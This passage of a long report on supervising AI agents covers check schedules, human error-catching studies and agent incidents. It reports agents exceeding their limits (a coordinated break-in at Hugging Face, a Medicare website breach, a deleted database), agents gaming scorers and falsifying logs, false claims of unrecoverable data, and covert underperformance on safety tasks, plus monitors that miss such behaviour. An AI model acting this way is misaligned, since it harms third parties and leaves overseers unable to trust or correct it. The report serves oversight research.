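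The experiment also can't show that this schedule is better than others, such as checks at equal intervals, because people compared it only with a check at the end. Waiting for the agent to work made up 78% of the measured time. That wait takes time from someone sitting at the screen, but not from a manager who leaves the purchasing agent running and does something else. For unattended work, then, saving time would justify fewer interruptions than it did in the experiment.

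### Checking more when a run is going badly

A fixed schedule treats all runs alike, though some need much more attention than others. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming problems. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and a second AI model, GPT-5.2, rather than a person, inspected its work at regular intervals and gave advice.

In a first run without a checker, the agent solved 145 of the 300 problems and failed the other 155. In later runs with checks, it solved 23.87% of the problems it had failed before when the checks came every three steps, but only 14.19% when they came every 15. It solved at least 88.28% of the problems it had already solved at every checking interval.

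Frequent checks therefore helped struggling runs, while healthy runs hardly needed them. But the gain was only 15 problems, and the comparison does not show how many of the 155 the agent would have solved on a second try without a checker.

Cadence, the system the researchers built, adjusts how often it checks based on how the run is going. It first checks after five steps, then waits two steps longer after each check that finds no serious problem, up to 20. If it finds that the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the next action, gives advice and returns to checking every five steps. A weaker agent solved 17% of the problems alone and 42.3% with Cadence. Giving the same kinds of advice on a fixed five-step schedule worked about as well (42.0%) but needed roughly a third more checks.

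Stronger agents benefited less, with the one running on GPT-5-mini going from 48.3% to 53.0%. Part of the benefit may also have come from a more capable model's advice rather than from the timing. A human supervisor could use the same rule, checking less often after good results and more often after bad ones, but would first have to recognize which results were bad. Simple warning signs aren't enough for that. When the researchers tried an existing system that looks for patterns such as repeated actions, it raised no alarm in 35 of the 152 failed runs. In most of those 35 runs, the agent had misunderstood the problem or fixed the wrong thing while appearing to make normal progress.

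### When a person should take back control

Sometimes a person needs to take over the work rather than take a quick look and give advice. Yan and colleagues model this as a choice between letting an agent work alone, which costs little, and having a person direct the work with AI help, which costs more but limits the spread of errors. They also use the model to choose how carefully the person checks and when to let the agent continue alone.

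The central assumption is that errors cluster, as earthquakes and their aftershocks do. In its simplest form, the error rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_i a\,e^{-b(t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary rate and the sum is over the times $t_i$ of earlier errors. Each error raises the rate by $a$, and the effect fades at speed $b$. An error therefore causes $a/b$ further errors directly, on average, and those can cause more. If $a/b$ is 0.5, there are eventually twice as many errors as the ordinary rate alone would produce. If it is 0.9, there are ten times as many, so preventing the spread can matter more than making the first error rarer.

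Yan and colleagues looked for clusters of errors in two sets of agent records. In both, a model that used information about earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. This evidence is useful but limited, because one test set contained only 52 errors, with provisional labels, and errors can cluster because a task is hard, even if none of them causes another.

They then trained a program to choose between the two ways of working in a simulation. It became more likely to hand control to the person after a burst of errors, and to the agent after a quiet period. In runs that began under the agent's control, the person was in charge 46% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when errors spread half as strongly, and 74% when they spread one and a half times as strongly. The person's share of the time also fell from 76% to 14% as the cost of human work rose from 75% to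 125% of its standard value.

These percentages come from invented costs, so they don't predict how much supervision a real firm needs. But they show that the speed at which errors spread can matter as much as the cost of human labor in deciding how much to supervise an agent. A purchasing agent that misreads one quote and moves on needs less supervision than one that copies the mistake into its notes.

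The model is not meant for emergencies, because it sets only how likely a handover is over the next stretch of time, and the agent may keep working for a while after the program has decided that a person should step in. It also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that when errors take time to find, more can build up before anyone takes over, and steady supervision may then be worth more, but they leave that case to later work.

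### Errors that nobody notices

Zhou and colleagues similarly assume that a check reveals whether the work is right. But in their first study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to fix it later. In the other two, which involved hotel bookings, it was unclear what counted as a mistake.

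Missing an error saves time, because nobody has to diagnose it or redo anything. A calculation that counts only the user's time therefore treats an undetected error as correct work.

Errors that people miss can make the schedule of checks less safe. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's estimated reliability as people confirm or reject its work. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its steps wrong and people notice half of the errors. The recorded error rate would be 2.5%. Under the chain-length formula, the recommended distance between checks would double from about 20 steps to about 40, although the agent had not improved. Longer stretches are harder to review, so people might then miss more errors, which would make the agent appear even more reliable.

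To find the true error rate, somebody has to examine some of the work much more thoroughly than usual, including work that looks fine. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of steps are wrong, a reviewer would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen steps and find no errors. Most of that effort would go into confirming correct work, so a schedule designed to save time would leave out this review. But without it, the firm can't know whether its schedule uses the right numbers.

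Hidden errors also do more damage the longer they stay in an agent's memory. If a wrong part number affects one order a day, a thorough monthly review of the notes would find it after about 15 bad orders on average, and a weekly review after three or four. A weekly review could be worthwhile even if it took more time than it saved, because the firm would receive fewer wrong parts.

### Harm that redoing the work cannot fix

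The scheduling model treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the work. That is reasonable for a badly edited image, but not for a message sent to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file.

Suppose the procurement manager needs five minutes to check an order, at a cost of $5, and the agent gets one order in 200 wrong. If a wrong order takes four hours to sort out, skipping the check saves five minutes per order and adds an average of 1.2 minutes of later repairs, so a manager who considered only time would drop the check.

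Now suppose that the supplier doesn't accept returns and each wrong order costs the firm $20,000. The average loss without a check is $100 per order. If the manager catches every wrong order, the $5 check is worth making until the agent gets fewer than one order in 4,000 wrong. If the manager catches only half of them, it is worth making until the rate falls below one in 2,000. Either way, the agent would have to become at least ten times as reliable before dropping the check made sense, even though the manager already wastes time checking correct orders.

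An action that nobody can undo also has to be checked before the agent takes it. In the five-step example, the fastest plan has the agent finish step 2 before anyone looks, which is too late if step 1 places the order. Zhou and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that future systems might require a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be.

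## How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Whether a $5 check on a $20,000 order pays off depends on how many wrong orders the manager catches. Approval records don't show this, because an approved mistake looks the same as an approved correct order. Recent experiments suggest that people supervising agents catch around half of the mistakes, though this varies widely between tasks, and that they often feel sure of work they should have rejected.

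### The ironies of automation

Long before AI agents, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the better an automatic system works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where an operator who runs the plant by hand stays in practice, while one who only monitors it gets rusty. When the monitoring operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal. That operator also has no feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

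Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Another problem, harder to fix, arises when a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

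Not all of this applies to agents. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, but a procurement manager can leave an order until the morning and look up the supplier. The half-hour limit matters mainly for people on the loop, who have to spot one bad order in a long list of good ones. Judging a better decision-maker is hard for anyone who reviews an agent's work, and it gets harder as agents improve.

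### Confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

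Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they did not fix the defect as when they did.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether:

| What the person did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
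| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. One task was to write a program that totals a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Testing helped little until people thought of a way the code might be wrong.

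A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with a flagged mistake, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, the supervisor of an agent that is nearly always right gets very few reminders to be careful.

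Feedback may help more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually worked, and their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better what to check, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general rate. A third of the tasks had hidden defects, far more than a good agent would produce, which should have made people more suspicious than usual. But missing a defect had no consequences for them, and at least one participant reported checking less for that reason.

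### Approving by habit

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on auto-approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often approvals work, because people file them only when something goes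 wrong.

Even a clear request may leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs may not be in the action itself. An order for 500 bolts looks fine unless the manager knows that the agent also ordered 500 yesterday.

If fatigue is the main problem, asking reviewers for approval less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action. But its results come from a model of attention, not a study of people.

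In an experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to people in the group, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved 46% of the seven, even though it had fewer requests to read. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about. All three groups reported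 feeling highly in control.

Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some participants may just have liked the extra help. For example, 88% of the group that decided on everything approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But that group also approved 32% of the other excessive actions. So sending people fewer requests doesn't by itself make them better at judging the ones that remain.

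An approval is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software should not treat repeated approvals as permission to stop asking, because they may come from habit or pressure to finish. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that if developers train agents on tired users' approvals, the agents may learn to present confident plans that are easy to skim. They raise this as a possible risk and have not measured it.

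### Trusting the agent's account

Most people don't want to read the full record of a long run, so they rely on the plan, the summary or the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company and an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first, participants had the agent work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

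The second study tested ways to summarize a finished run. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap.

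The researchers then built the list into a full interface and compared it with the ordinary log. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each version. But they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the log. With only 12 participants, this is far from certain, but it suggests that a better summary can make a check feel more thorough without helping people catch more mistakes.

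Sometimes the final answer doesn't reflect the agents' work. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of agents, a content filter crashed the program and the harness then issued an answer that no agent had written.

Experienced programmers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers rarely watched agents as they worked. Many assumed the agent had followed its plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But they varied their effort. One read every line of code that other systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

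### Too little time, too little skill, or too late

Careful checking takes up time the agent was supposed to save. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although catching a defect also creates more work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review code again after every fix because the agent might have changed something else. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload at every level of experience, because they still had to understand the code and also had to compare it with the AI's explanation.

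More time doesn't help someone who can't judge the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the pattern suggests that knowing the work matters more for a checker than knowing the tool.

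Even trained people with plenty of time find long records hard to judge. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three computer science students marked the steps they thought were mistakes in 50 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is less clear whether using AI makes people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, including early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But being less mentally active while a machine helps is different from being unable to do the work later. Bainbridge's version of the problem would also take years to appear, because the automated plants of 1983 still relied on people who had learned to run them by hand. The next generation of operators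 would not have that experience, and Catalini and colleagues fear the same for the people who check AI.

A skilled person can also intervene too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

If people miss about half of an agent's mistakes, a firm might lose little by dropping human review. It might even gain, because people also overrule agents when the agents are right.

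The best-known evidence for this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and two colleagues, which combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

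On average, people and AI working together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depended on which was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better alone, and fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. So as AI overtakes people at more tasks, adding a person would lower average performance in more of them.

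Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The same review cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed AI. People also discount correct AI advice.

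*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found losses in decisions but gains in creating content, and no clear overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The same team has since repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The uncertainty range for that loss, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the earlier figure, so the loss has not clearly grown.

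Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured how well the AI did alone, so the evidence of a loss comes from a small part of the research. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job, although this is only a correlation.

These averages are good evidence against having a person second-guess every decision of a more accurate AI. They are weaker evidence against checking for rare, expensive mistakes, because accuracy counts every error equally. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Suppose the procurement manager does equally well in the earlier example, where one order in 200 is wrong at a cost of $20,000, and that refusing a correct order costs $50 in delay:

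| | No check | Manager checks |
|---|---|---|
| Orders handled correctly | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Average cost of wrong orders | $100 | $40 |
| Average cost of refusing correct orders | $0 | $3 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $5 |
| Total per order | $100 | $48 |

The manager makes the results much less accurate but still halves the cost. In practice, the manager would probably catch fewer than 60% of wrong orders, because these would be far rarer than the excessive actions in the experiment. But the check saves more than it costs if the manager catches more than 8%.

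An average score also doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the work can go ahead despite an objection, from a gate that blocks it. Even a reviewer with excellent judgment can't prevent a bad order without the power to refuse it.

A firm may also want a person to answer for what the agent does. An engineer quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) checks results "line by line" for this reason, and finds the work harder with AI. But Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a final approval step can leave people formally responsible for work they don't understand. If a manager approves 300 orders a day without reading them, the firm has someone to hold responsible but little protection against the agent's mistakes.

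### Which human checks are worth keeping

Little evidence supports having someone watch an agent for hours, approve every routine action or read a summary after the work is done. A human check is most likely to be worthwhile before an expensive or irreversible action, if the person knows the work, has time to examine it and can stop the action.

For the purchasing agent, the manager might have to approve only large orders and new suppliers. The screen should show the original part request and the supplier's quote side by side, instead of the agent's description of them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The manager could write down the price they expect to pay, though this would be reasonable only for ten orders a month, not for 300 a day.

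The manager also needs to stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. The manager could do this on a small scale by choosing one supplier a week unaided.

The firm can test the check by planting mistakes, another method on Mitchell and colleagues' list. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if somebody artificially makes it fail more often, so the firm should tell the manager afterwards which orders were tests. That might also improve the manager's checking, as feedback seemed to do for the programmers.

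Suppose the manager catches 8 of 20 planted mistakes. The catch rate is about 40%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. If the manager also rejects two wrong orders per thousand that weren't planted, the agent is probably making about five mistakes per thousand, and three are getting through. This assumes the agent's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

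## What agents have done when nobody was checking

A firm can plant mistakes to learn how well its manager checks orders, but not to learn what its agents do when the manager isn't looking. Some of the best evidence on that comes from agents that OpenAI ran internally in 2026. In June and again in July, such agents broke into another organization's computers while trying to complete a task, and OpenAI realized only afterwards what they had done.

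### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent got an exercise from a benchmark called ExploitGym and an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, so that the test would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI attributes most of the activity described in its technical report on what followed to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

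OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents impossible exercises. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later studied the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

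The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. They had already figured out, within hours of the first messages, how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, largely because they thought it would help the others.

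Similar behavior had begun in May with ordinary tasks. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried to break into the shared service to get them. A few days later, an agent that lacked a different file left one of the first messages on the board, asking other agents to upload it. In an office, the request might have gone to a person, who would then have had a chance to see that the task was broken.

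OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. This matters for agents that work indefinitely, because an agent with a limited budget eventually has to give up. By the morning of July 12, many of the attacking agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little of use.

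Hugging Face detected and analyzed the break-in largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had copied four private code repositories and some internal data, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, the last of them after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, day and night. No person could have reviewed each one properly, although refusing a few early ones might have been enough to stop the attack.

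### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, but OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call. They had several chances to see that something was wrong:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on leaving messages |
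| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After the shared service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, tightened access and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
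| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

The alert on July 19 concerned other things that agents had done inside OpenAI, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials. By then, it had been 12 days since the agents reached the internet and a week since the attack ended. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the attack.

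A human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented all this. On June 27, people learned that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the test continue. On July 5 they acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a security hole to close. The leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. Requiring someone's approval to resume tests would have helped only if that person had understood more than the staff did at the time. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

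This account of the alerts is OpenAI's own, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. They took no payment and read more than a thousand of the agents' records, but they had only six days on site. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they report that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

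The investigators also found that agents had falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7% of the records examined. The changes were small and, in the cases they saw, were aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Still, a supervisor who relied on those entries would have been wrong about what the agent had done.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It has since built a test based on the incident, which measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on this failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI knew what to test for.

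### What the pause cost

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service in which agents ran code during training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

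Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the pause the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but OpenAI has not published a total. The monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards is ongoing and, according to the company, uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

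The loss from the delay itself is harder to estimate because some of the computers were used for other work. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra on August 7, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI, increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A firm with other uses for its computers therefore loses less by stopping one project than the project's size suggests. For the same reason, pausing one model may do little to slow a company's research overall.

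### A breach that nobody reported for 12 weeks

The agents in the ExploitGym tests had been told to practice hacking, but in June another of OpenAI's internal agents had the harmless-sounding task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. Early on June 19, Canberra time, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that included some non-public material. Like the agents in the July tests, it lacked safeguards that OpenAI's public models have.

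Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
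| September 11 | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it waited for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. But most of the delay came before OpenAI wrote to anyone, and four weeks of it passed after its own staff had recorded the incident.

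The direct damage seems to have been small. The agent read parts of the website's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information. The political consequences were larger. OpenAI apologized and promised to set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government has announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

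A reader checking the finished report on medical spending might well have missed this breach. The reader would have wanted to know whether the figures were right, and figures taken from a government website without permission could still be accurate. To catch the breach, the reader would have had to ask how the agent got them.

### How common such cases are

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching back through billions of runs. One breach among billions isn't a usable estimate of how rare such breaches are, because the search may have missed others and most of those runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to break into anything.

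Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents getting out of test environments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

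So the problem extends beyond one company or model. But incident counts don't show how often incidents happen unless the number of runs that could have produced one is also known, and these counts come mainly from AI developers' own tests, often with safeguards turned off. An AI agent that handles a company's purchasing has less reason to attack anybody than the agents in those tests, and usually less computing power. However, few companies would search their agents' old records for break-ins, so incidents in ordinary use are also less likely to be discovered. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, which would make the causes and frequency of incidents easier to judge.

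### Ordinary business failures

Agents can do damage in ordinary business without breaking into anything. *Project Vend* describes an experiment in 2025 in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. It bought metal cubes after a customer asked for one and sold them for less than it had paid. It let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time it told them to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop lost money. People were following the experiment, so the mistakes weren't hidden. But each sale looked like normal business, and only the accounts as a whole showed that the agent was running the shop badly.

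In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming company. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that was impossible.

The agent's human supervisor was paying attention and had given a clear order, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database, so nothing enforced the order. If Lemkin had believed the agent's account of the damage, a temporary loss could have become permanent.

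### Work that only looks finished

Most misconduct by agents is probably confined to the task, such as passing an automatic test without doing the work. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute measures this with an AI monitor that reads the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. The monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its results as minimum rates.

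Cheating can greatly change a measurement of a model's ability. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model broke the rules. The lower figure counts those attempts as failures, so someone who checked only whether the final answer passed would have credited the model with a horizon about 25 times longer than someone who also checked how the model got there. Neither figure is a good measure of what the model could do without cheating, because an attempt in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly.

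How often an agent cheats depends heavily on its model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At those rates, an agent that did 50 jobs a day would cheat about twice a week with the first model, twice a day with the second and 31 times a day with the third. The rates could differ in practice, because ordinary jobs can offer more or fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios did. Even so, a firm that ignores the model when deciding how often to check its agent could check far too rarely or far too often.

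An agent can also quietly do less than it is able to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research to make models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

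A person reviewing the safety work alone would have had little reason for suspicion, since the model failed most of the items either way and a failed item would simply look hard. The gap appears only in a large comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, a firm would have to grade about 490 items of each kind, assuming the items were independent. It would also have to guess that the description of the work made the difference.

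## Safeguards for agents that run for long periods

If neither people nor monitors reliably notice what an agent does wrong, a company has to decide in advance what the agent may do, when it must wait and how to repair any damage. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising each step, the checking moves into the harness, the software around the agent. In what they call the reduced-supervision paradox, an agent is more valuable when nobody has to watch it, but holding anyone to account for its actions then depends more on the harness.

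One worry is that a harness may record everything an agent does without preventing any mistakes. A company could have a perfect log of a bad purchase, but people would get involved only after the money was spent, when they would have to find and fix the mistake.

### One purchase in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo follow an agent's action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order 2,000 bearings for $18,000 from a supplier the company has never used:

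| Stage | What the company needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A rule on what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when | The agent's login works with any supplier, whatever the rule allows |
| Action | A clear view of the step that commits the money, which is sending the order | The agent's summary mentions only that stock is back to normal |
| Trace | A record linking the low-stock alert, the spending rule, the quote and the order | The log shows the order but not which rule allowed it |
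| Checkpoint | A pause before the order goes out, and someone who can refuse it | The request reaches the manager after the supplier has shipped |
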